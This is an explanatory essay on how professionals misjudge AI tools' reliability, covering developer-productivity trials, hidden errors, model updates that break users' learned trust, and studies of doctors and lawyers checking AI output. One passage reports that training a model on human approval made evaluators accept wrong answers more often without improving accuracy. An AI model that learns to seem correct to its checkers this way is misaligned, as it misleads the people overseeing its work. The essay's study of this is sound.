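For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large, well-established software projects, who had worked on their project for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers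 mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 246 tasks in all, averaging about two hours each.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they knew which ones would be long. They also exercised a great deal of item-level judgement. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. But they misjudged the tool's overall effect, and Becker and colleagues list its low reliability among five likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers saw the individual errors but seem to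 have underestimated how long it took to deal with them.

The feedback developers got can explain this. A failed test shows them that their code is wrong, but nothing shows them how long a task would have taken without AI, because nobody does the same task twice. The researchers could see the difference only by comparing many tasks in two randomly chosen groups. They also found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

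The trial was small, the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and the models used are now old. The developers knew their own code extremely well, which left less for an AI to contribute, so the result may not hold for people working on small or unfamiliar projects. The trial also measured time, not errors, so it is indirect evidence about judging reliability.

In August 2025, METR began a similar experiment to test newer tools, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect or a slowdown. METR (2026) thinks developers probably work faster with AI than they did in early 2025, but it calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

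Some developers declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Since the missing developers and tasks were probably those for which AI helped most, METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds up developers.

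The organisation is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from picking their tasks but make it even harder to recruit those who rely on AI most. Individual users have a similar problem, because they need recent experience of working without a tool to notice how much it helps or hinders them, and many no longer want to work without it.

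METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains, including the gap of about 40 percentage points between participants' estimates and the measured effect in its 2025 trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

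Respondents who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains. This could be because practice makes people better at using the tools, or because enthusiasts start earlier and stay longer. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or do different work. If knowing about the trial did make their estimates more accurate, it corrected an error that daily use hadn't corrected for other respondents.

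People who use AI can misjudge the quality of their results as well as their speed. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues let 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, but we would expect the opposite if familiarity with AI improved calibration.

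### Who finds out that the tool was wrong

How much a professional can learn from using a tool depends on what happens to an output after she accepts it, which varies greatly between tasks.

| Output | What reveals an error | How soon | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | A test fails | Seconds or minutes | Faults that no test covers |
| A legal citation | The lawyer looks up the case | Minutes | A real case that doesn't support the claim, if she only checks that it exists |
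| A suggested diagnosis | Later tests or the course of the illness | Days to months | Errors in patients who recover anyway or see another doctor |
| Advice to settle a dispute | Usually nothing | Often never | Most errors |

Code and citations come closest to Hogarth's kind environment. Biswas and colleagues name both as cases where users can verify an answer themselves. The last two rows illustrate the problems Jones and colleagues expect outside the laboratory, where feedback may come late, depend on many other causes, or never come.

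A doctor who accepts an AI tool's suggestion that a patient's cough comes from acid reflux may never learn whether the tool was right. If the patient feels better six weeks later, the treatment may have worked, or the cough may have cleared up by itself. If he doesn't, he may go to a different doctor, and the first doctor will count the case as a success. Even when she learns the truth, it may be months later, and the vendor may have changed the model by then. A lawyer who follows a tool's advice to settle a case will never know what verdict she would have got at trial.

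Feedback on errors can vary as much within a profession as between professions. A programmer learns at once when a function crashes, but may not learn for years that its design makes the program hard to maintain. A journalist can check a quotation against the recording in a minute. But if a summary of 5,000 leaked pages omits the most important one, nothing in the summary will show the omission, and readers won't know to complain about the missing story.

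Feedback can also mislead people because their own suspicions determine what they check. Reader A, one of the three imaginary lawyers in the comparison of discernment and scepticism, rejected 10 of 100 answers and caught only 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Suppose A looks up the 10 suspicious answers and uses the other 90 without checking them. If A never discovers the other 15 errors, A will conclude that the tool errs 5% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. A will also believe that every wrong answer looked suspicious, since all the known errors did.

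Another year of working like this would make A more confident but no better informed, like the doctor with the typhoid patients. If A looked up 10 of the 90 accepted answers, chosen at random, there would be an 86% chance of finding at least one error, which would show A that some wrong answers look fine. A lawyer who rejects suspicious answers without looking them up has the opposite problem. Half the answers that A rejected were right, but a lawyer who never checked them would go on thinking they were all wrong.

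### What practice does teach

People can still learn quickly from experience about the aspects of a tool that are visible as soon as it responds. Someone who asks for a one-page summary and gets three pages sees the problem at once and can try a different wording a minute later. After a few weeks, she will probably know how to get the length, format and level of detail she wants. But she would have to check separately whether the new wording also made the summary more accurate.

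People also learn what kinds of mistake a tool tends to make. A lawyer who has twice caught her tool relying on an overruled case will check for that the next time. Her checks become more efficient because she knows where to look first, but she learns only about the kinds of mistake that someone catches.

Experienced users can also learn which tasks make the tool's errors easy to detect, and use it mostly for those. A programmer might have it write functions that existing tests will check, and make the design decisions herself. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers chose not to use AI in about one in six of the tasks where it was allowed, among those whose recordings the researchers analysed for this. Users who choose tasks well have less need to know the tool's exact error rate, since they will discover most errors soon enough.

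Professionals may also learn something about a tool's reliability without outside feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people came to recognise poor human advisers without seeing the right answers, possibly because some advice was obviously far off. For example, anyone who knows roughly when the US constitution was written can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is wrong. Users who know more about a subject will notice such errors more often.

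Their own data partly fit this. Across the four experiments, people who were 50% sure of their answer gave way to the AI's true and false arguments about equally often, while people who were 90% sure gave way to true arguments about 17 points more often. But the students who resisted false arguments without losing trust in the adviser show that noticing errors is not enough. A professional also has to treat those errors as evidence about the tool, rather than as isolated mishaps.

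People may also apply what they learn on tasks with good feedback to tasks where it doesn't hold. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues carried their beliefs about the assistant from one kind of task to the next, although its accuracy on the two was unrelated. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Suppose a programmer's estimate has risen by 30 points after months of watching the assistant's code pass its tests. If she followed the same pattern, her estimate for its advice on software licences would be 9 to 12 points higher, even though she had never checked that advice.

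## What an update does to what a user has learned

After a year of use, the lawyer in Ohio may know that her research tool is good at finding cases but often wrong about regional differences in the law. She learned this from the versions she has used so far, and the vendor can replace the model, the documents or the instructions overnight. How much her experience still helps her then depends on what changed and on whether she can tell.

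### What can change

The table lists the main kinds of update and what a user can notice about each.

| Update | What the user may see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | A new name or a notice, if the vendor gives one | Which kinds of answer got better or worse |
| A new default model, or software that picks a model for each question | Faster or slower answers, a different label in the menu | Which model answered, if the product doesn't show it |
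| New instructions or safeguards around the model | More refusals or warnings, a different tone | The wording of the instructions and its effect on accuracy |
| A changed document collection | New sources in the citations | Relevant documents that the search no longer finds |
| A retired model | An old name disappears from the menu | How the replacement differs on her own work |

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) also covers changes that leave the output alone but alter how people should read it. Suppose a vendor starts labeling answers "high confidence" that it used to label "medium". The answers would be the same, but a lawyer who had learned to skip checks on "high confidence" answers would now skip too many checks.

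One announcement can contain several kinds of update, such as when OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's chat page and set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 Sol. Free users did not get the new model, so two colleagues discussing "ChatGPT" that month could have been describing different models.

Copies of the same product can also differ from place to place. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters the same findings at two hospitals and gets two different diagnoses, because each hospital has updated its copy with its own patients' data. Two offices of a law firm would have a similar problem if they connected the same research tool to different document collections, and experience with the tool in one office would be a poor guide to using it in the other.

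A tool can also give a different answer when nothing has changed, because the software usually picks words partly at random. In the obscure case, where the model put 60% on 1994, a person who asks twice will get two different years more than half the time. One changed answer is therefore very weak evidence of an update. A drop from 12 of 20 answers giving 1994 in the spring to 2 of 20 in the autumn would be much stronger evidence, but few people ask a tool the same question 20 times and keep the results.

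### Why users can't say what changed

Hatherley calls the user's problem update opacity, which occurs when even experts who inspect a model cannot say why it now gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a second patient whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect. The newer version could be wrong in this case, and the doctor has no way to find out why the diagnoses differ.

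This differs from the more familiar complaint that AI systems are black boxes, which concerns a single version. Some software can highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis. Even if the highlighting is accurate, it explains only the current diagnosis, not why last month's version gave a different one. Hatherley suggests that developers could build explanations that compare two versions, but he expects that these would also be approximations and would give busy people more to read.

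His definition uses one output from before the update and one from after it. With a generative tool, two answers may differ by chance, so it makes more sense to compare the range of answers each version tends to give.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways in which information about a change fails to reach the people who need it:

- Nobody recorded the change in a usable form.
- A record exists, but the user can't get at it, perhaps because it sits in technical documents or in another department, or because she must decide before she could find it.
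- The user has the information but can't do anything with it, because it is too detailed, too abstract or too technical.

The lawyer could read a vendor's note that it has "improved search ranking" and still not know whether the tool misses fewer Sixth Circuit exceptions than before. More notices would not necessarily help, and Ferrario and Hatherley propose that vendors disclose only the changes that matter for how people rely on a system.

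According to Hatherley, update opacity is worst for people who already know a system well and are confident in it. Unlike newcomers, they have learned when to accept its outputs and when to reject them, and an update can make that knowledge wrong without their noticing.

Hatherley considers the objection that this holds AI to a double standard, since human experts also change their minds and medical guidelines change without every doctor learning why. He replies that unexplained changes cause problems in those cases too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and poorly explained changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But a diagnostic model cannot explain why its advice changed, whereas a colleague usually can, and one update can affect millions of decisions at once.

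The first part of this reply needs some adjustment for language models, because a user can ask a model why its answer has changed and get a fluent explanation. But the current version normally has no access to the computations of the version it replaced. Unless the vendor has supplied a description of the change, the explanation is a guess about a system the model can't inspect.

Reliability depends on the group of cases, which weakens another objection, that users don't need to know why an answer changed if tests show that the new version is reliable. Hatherley points out that a comparison between a doctor and an AI system can come out differently for the whole population, the local community and patients with one disease, and that nothing settles which of these should count. The same is true of a comparison between two versions of a tool. Still, the lawyer can often avoid the problem by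 reading the source. If the statute plainly confirms the new answer, she doesn't need to know why the old one was different. Update opacity does most harm where no such check is available, or where she had learned that she could skip it.

### More accurate overall, but wrong on trusted cases

Suppose the lawyer has saved 50 questions from past work, with the correct answers. The old version of her tool gets 44 right and 6 wrong. The new version gets 5 of those 6 right but misses 4 that the old version got right.

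| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Old version wrong | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The update raised accuracy from 88% to 90%, but the new version gets 4 cases wrong that the old one got right. These regressions make up 9% of the 44 cases the user had learned to trust.

Now suppose she knew the old version's weaknesses perfectly. She accepted its answers to the 44 kinds of question it could handle, checked its answers to the other 6, and caught every error. If she does the same after the update, she catches only one error and passes 4 wrong answers on to her clients, even though the tool now makes 5 errors instead of 6.

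A colleague who knows nothing about the tool's weaknesses and accepts every answer has 6 wrong answers before the update and 5 after it. The lawyer still does slightly better, with 4. But her knowledge helped her avoid 6 errors before the update, and now it helps her avoid only 1 of 5.

She could not have told from the two accuracy figures how many answers had gone from right to wrong. Accuracy on these 50 questions would rise from 88% to 90% if the new version fixed one old error and made no new ones, but also if it fixed all 6 old errors and made 5 new ones. To find out, she has to compare the versions question by question. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring this with a compatibility score, which Hatherley quotes. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 40 out of 44, or 91%.

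The example is simpler than real work. Nobody knows a tool's weaknesses perfectly, and some of the 4 regressions might be random variation that would disappear if she asked again.

### An experiment with better and worse updates

Bansal and colleagues tested whether regressions of this kind harm people's decisions. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter account of the work, describes an experiment in which people made 150 decisions with advice from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the classifier, which was right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time. The new version was compatible with the old one for some participants, while for others it made errors in cases the old version had got right.

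The compatible update improved the joint performance of person and program, while the incompatible one made it worse, even though the program itself had become more accurate. Performance rose as people learned where the first version failed, then levelled off. The update disrupted performance, which later settled again. Participants had therefore lost useful knowledge of where the program failed, but they could learn this again.

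A professional may not relearn as easily as the participants did, who had 75 rounds with each version. A lawyer who did one thorough check per working day would need 15 weeks to do 75, about twice the median time a leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. The program in the experiment also did one narrow task, so participants had only one pattern of errors to learn. A legal research tool may have a different pattern for every area of law.

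Developers can train a model to reduce regressions. Ordinary training counts all errors equally, so in the 50-question example it would favour the new version, with 5 errors, over an alternative that fixed one old error, made one new one and ended up with 6. Bansal and colleagues developed a method that adds a penalty for errors the old version didn't make. If such errors count double, the new version's total penalty is 5 + 4 = 9 and the alternative's is 6 + 1 = 7, so training would favour the alternative. Users would then have one regression to cope with instead of four, but accuracy would be 2 percentage points lower.

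Whether that is a good trade depends on the user. The colleague who accepts everything would prefer the more accurate version, and the lawyer who knows the old one well would prefer the compatible one. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to address this by fitting the compatibility penalty to individual users. In one data set, the best approach improved the trade-off by about 4% for some groups of users and about 60% for another. Personalizing the penalty would be hard for a company that serves one general model to millions of people, because each user has learned to trust it on different cases.

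### Whether people notice

An experienced user might protect herself by noticing that the tool behaves differently. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can. They asked 252 people recruited online to use face recognition software to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. Each participant worked on eight searches. Each search used one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021, and participants weren't told which. After every search but the first, they judged whether the model was the same as in the previous one.

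Participants were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When the model had changed, 57% correctly said so, but when it had stayed the same, about 62% also said it had changed. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at spotting a change than at recognising that there hadn't been one, but this difference reflects a tendency to answer "different" in both cases. Participants' d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two cases apart, was about −0.1, so they showed no ability to detect the change.

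This is surprising because the difference between the models was so easy to see. In a small test beforehand, the old model returned about 378 possible matches per search on average, and the new one about 20. The screen on which participants compared the two searches displayed the number of results, but they paid little attention to it and judged the searches by how accurate each had seemed.

Participants nevertheless rated the new model as more accurate, giving it an average of 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old one. They could see that some searches had gone better but couldn't tell whether the model or the photograph was the reason. Professionals face the same difficulty, because they rarely ask the same question twice. If a tool handles Tuesday's contract worse than Monday's, Tuesday's contract may just have been harder.

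The better model improved the participants' own results only a little. They identified 63% of the correct matches it returned, compared with 56% for the old model, but made about as many false identifications with both. These results come from eight searches by people new to the task. Someone with a year's experience has firmer expectations and might notice when a tool behaves differently.

### Whether trust follows the tool

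Some research suggests that people assume an update has helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people trained a program to move around a grid, collect coloured balls and avoid lava. They corrected its moves over five rounds, and after each round the researchers offered an updated version. Participants knew that an update could make the program worse. Most of them saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The analysis covers 280 people, including a group that saw no comparison and got every update automatically.

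One group watched both versions on the board they had just used to make their corrections. This group rejected only 42% of the updates that lowered the program's average score across 18 boards. Another group watched both versions on the board where their scores differed most, and rejected 73% of such updates. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw.

The comparison on the familiar board resembles what many professionals would do after an update. A lawyer whose tool misread a statute last week will probably try the same question again. If the answer is now correct, she learns that the vendor fixed that error but learns little about how the tool handles the rest of her work. Participants in the experiment may also have been especially inclined to accept the updates because they had supplied the corrections themselves.

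Merely announcing an update may raise trust. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people classify shapes or animals with a simulated AI that was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the final phase, some participants read that the underlying model had been updated, and others read an apology, a promise, a denial or nothing. The AI's accuracy was the same for everyone. Trust recovered only partly among participants who read nothing, but rose above its original level among those who read about a model update.

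Solomon and colleagues cite a 2020 conference paper by Zhang and others for the claim that users often keep their trust when an update reduces performance. But dblp's contents list for that conference, *25th IUI 2020* (2020), doesn't include such a paper, and it shows other papers on the pages cited. The claim may well be true, but for now the evidence for it has to come from experiments like the one with the grid.

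Other evidence suggests that people can adjust when a system changes. *How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems* (2024) describes a test in which 27 people gave a simulated voice assistant for cars three batches of ten commands. Before each new batch, they heard that the system had been upgraded. In fact its success rate, which was 50%, 70% or 90% in each batch, could go up, go down or stay the same. People's estimates of the success rate followed the current version, with no significant influence from earlier ones. The sample was tiny and the main result only just reached statistical significance, but it makes sense because the error is obvious when someone asks a car to open a window and the window stays shut.

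Trust can also stay too low after a tool improves. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) measured trust by how much people would bet on an AI's answers. Five answers with misleading statements of confidence were enough to affect trust for a long time. Someone badly misled by an old version may therefore keep avoiding a new one that no longer makes the mistake.

Together, the experiments suggest that people adjust their trust to match an updated tool when its errors are easy to see, and otherwise rely on first impressions, the vendor's announcement or a few familiar cases.

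### Judging the new version by a few familiar tasks

Participants in the study by Pareek and colleagues seemed to use the AI's performance on familiar images to judge how well it did on unfamiliar ones. They could tell at once whether the AI was right about a cat or a circle, but not about a markhor (a wild goat) or a shape invented for the study. When the AI began to make mistakes on the familiar images, they also agreed with it less often on the unfamiliar ones. Pareek and colleagues note that judging the AI this way works only as long as its accuracy on the two kinds of image is similar.

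A language model can do well on one task and badly on another that seems equally difficult to a person. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it.

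Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people guess what a model can and can't do. They collected about 19,000 examples of people using a model's success or failure on one question to judge how likely it was to succeed on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes didn't follow the pattern people expected.

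Both studies' findings about particular tasks are now out of date, because newer models have replaced GPT-4 and the boundary will have moved. But a moving boundary makes the inference harder. After an update, the lawyer might try three employment questions whose answers she knows, see that the new version gets them all right, and conclude that it has also improved on tax.

### If most updates are improvements

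One could argue that this worry is exaggerated because AI models have been getting better for years, so a user whose trust is based on an older version will usually underestimate the new one. She would then check a little more than she needs to, which wastes some time but does no serious harm.

This argument works well for people who judge a tool by a single overall error rate. If a lawyer believes that her tool errs 12% of the time and an update lowers the rate to 10%, her outdated belief makes her more cautious than she needs to be. As the rule for checking showed, checking too much usually does less harm than checking too little.

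The argument fails for someone who has learned which kinds of answer she can leave unchecked. In the 50-question example, the fixes all fall on questions she was checking anyway. If a check costs $50, the 5 fixes can save her at most $250, and only once she discovers them. The 4 regressions fall on answers she no longer checks. They cost her more than the fixes save if each wrong answer costs more than $62.50, an amount that mistakes in legal work easily exceed. An update can therefore improve a tool by every overall measure and still leave the users who know it best worse off until they have relearned it.

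Some updates also lower accuracy, at least for part of the work. Hatherley cites research in which adding training data sometimes reduced a model's overall accuracy or its performance on the group it served worst. Eyuboglu et al. (2024) give the example of a newspaper that uses a commercial AI service on its archive. An update could make the service worse on historic photos, and neither the newspaper nor the provider would know without a more detailed evaluation. According to the study of voice assistants, a company may also temporarily downgrade some functions to balance the demand for computing power.

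The reply also holds only if trust stays where it was before the update. If the announcement itself raises trust, as it did in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, users won't err towards caution. They may check less when their knowledge of the tool's weaknesses is least reliable.

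## Whether subject expertise carries over from one tool to the next

A lawyer who knows that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* can reject a memo that relies on *Casey*, even if an update has made her knowledge of her research tool out of date. Similarly, a doctor who knows the safe dose of a drug can spot an unsafe one, and a programmer who knows what a function should return can spot a wrong result. If such knowledge is enough, professionals can judge every output without learning how each new version behaves.

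Some errors are visible only to people who know the field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests of AI reviewers on short pieces of code, each with one planted bug that broke a convention of some trade. One piece called for aircraft maintenance only once a plane had passed its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, when passing either should be enough. Another taxed all income at a single rate instead of bracket by bracket. The reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending largely on whether the mistake was evident from the code alone. An aircraft engineer who can read code would notice the error in the maintenance rule at once, whichever tool had written it.

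Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, use Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of skill to explain what such an engineer has that others lack. In this model, beginners follow explicit rules, while experts grasp a familiar situation directly and sense when something has started to go wrong. An experienced nurse may notice a change in a patient's breathing or colour before the monitors register it. Critics such as the psychologist Fernand Gobet think the model underrates how much experts analyse. The dispute matters here because the nurse relies on signs from the patient, and a fluent memo offers few such signs. If experts find errors by analysis, they can still find them in a memo, but the analysis takes up time the tool was supposed to save.

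For expertise to carry over, professionals must notice errors in what they read, keep looking when errors become rare, maintain their knowledge, and pass it on. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

### What experts catch and what they miss

A 2024 study gave an early reason to doubt that subject expertise carries over from one tool to the next. Zhou and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, compared older and newer models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The newer models declined fewer questions but gave more wrong answers that looked sensible. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones. At every level of difficulty, including easy questions, the models made some errors and the checkers missed some of them.

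Wen and colleagues studied the effect of training a model on human approval, a common way to make its answers more useful. The training didn't make the model better at reading comprehension or programming, but people judging its answers accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. These people had only a few minutes per answer, and the checkers in the *Nature* study were lay people recruited online, so neither result settles what a specialist with enough time could do.

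Newer models make fewer errors on many tasks, but the remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to see. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this on 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after their specialist training. The researchers built an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and gives an answer with linked citations. For this experiment it ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

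With the assistant, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or the assistant, but not both, was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Took right advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
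| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

Knowing the subject helps people tell right advice from wrong. The physicians in the bottom row accepted right advice 29 points more often than wrong advice. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which lay people judged hotel reviews, the gap was between 2 and 8 points.

The physicians were much worse at rejecting the assistant's wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it. In 23 of the 48 cases in the right-hand column, they thought at least one source supported the assistant's mistake, although they had just picked the right answer. They gave up their own answer in about two-thirds of these 23 cases. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the physicians may have been less sure of their first answers in these cases. Even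 so, retrieval tools are designed to supply citations that appear to support their answers.

Seeing a model's reasoning may not help professionals judge its answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a model tended not to improve their diagnosis, and sometimes did worse. Showing them the model's step-by-step reasoning did not reduce this effect, though the study's estimates are very imprecise.

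Other studies planted the errors. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained mistakes. Only one doctor addressed all four, and the doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those who received suggestions with serious errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free ones.

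Experience seems to make professionals less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI product's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions and made the first ten correct to build trust, so the figures don't describe any real product.

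The evidence on programmers is older or less direct. In a 2023 controlled study cited by *scicode-lint* (2026), developers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), one recent analysis found that 45% of AI-written code samples failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better.

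In law, the evidence comes mainly from mistakes that reached a court. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) mentions an Australian King's Counsel, a rank for leading barristers, who apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for citing non-existent judgments in a murder case. We can't calculate a detection rate from such cases because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers remove before filing. But they do show that even senior lawyers can miss fabricated citations. However much law readers know, they have to look up an unfamiliar case to find out whether it is invented.

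### Errors that expertise can't reveal

Like invented cases, many AI errors contradict a document rather than the professional's own knowledge. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives a medical example. An AI summary of a patient's record stated that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse. Doses are often raised for this reason, so an expert has no reason to doubt the statement. A clinician found the error only by checking the full record, which showed that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug well.

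Public defenders in the United States describe the same problem in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). One asked commercial legal tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but misdescribed it. Others found misleading summaries harder to detect than plain citation errors. A lawyer who has handled many insanity cases might suspect such an error, but one new to the issue would have to read the decision to find it.

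Professionals judge AI outputs better when they already know the facts that an output should contain. For example, a doctor reviewing an AI-drafted note of a consultation knows what was said because they were in the room. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently corrected names, drug doses and details of tests. *For the record*, a review of such tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions are harder to spot.

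People defer more readily to an output the harder it is to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Some experts have another AI system check the output instead. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. When commenting on claims about a paper's code, some wrote that they had checked the claim with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, or had not gone through the code themselves. An AI check may well catch the error, but the scientist's verdict then depends partly on how reliable the second tool is, which an update can change.

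### When experts turn down good advice

Judging outputs on their merits also means accepting correct ones, which experts often fail to do. In the dermatology experiment, the physicians kept a wrong answer 61 times after seeing correct advice, but gave up a correct answer only 17 times after seeing wrong advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial by the same group on managing patients' care, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physicians using it took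 longer and did not automatically beat the model alone.

The most detailed record of professionals setting AI advice aside comes from 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinicians could press a button to send their notes to GPT-4o and receive comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Kucharski writes in *Benchmark bickering* that the clinicians ignored just over 60% of the tool's suggestions for their notes. The original study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), counted consultations, not individual suggestions. A panel of doctors later reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 and in 917 of them, or 62%, the clinician had made no changes to the notes in response to the comments.

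The panel had no safety concern about 63% of the original notes, so leaving the notes alone was often reasonable. But in 362 of the 917 consultations where clinicians ignored the tool, or about two in five, it had given helpful advice about a risk in the notes, and ignoring it was a mistake by the panel's judgement.

Agweyu and colleagues also report that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. (The figure for beneficial advice is about 25% if calculated from the 118 cases in which advice reduced a risk and the 362 in which clinicians passed it over.) At face value, this would mean the clinicians were worse than random at telling good advice from bad.

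Part of the gap may exist because clinicians stuck to their first plan, not because they found bad advice more convincing. Following the beneficial advice meant changing a plan, whereas much of the harmful advice may have required no change. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases the panel had classed as major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who never changed anything would therefore seem to follow that advice while ignoring the good advice.

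They also had some reason to distrust the tool. It sometimes recommended tests that the clinics didn't have or medicines that were not on local lists, and clinicians said in a parallel study that such replies had made them lose confidence in it. Most staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, so the results may not carry over to specialists. The panel also couldn't see anything a clinician thought or did but didn't write down.

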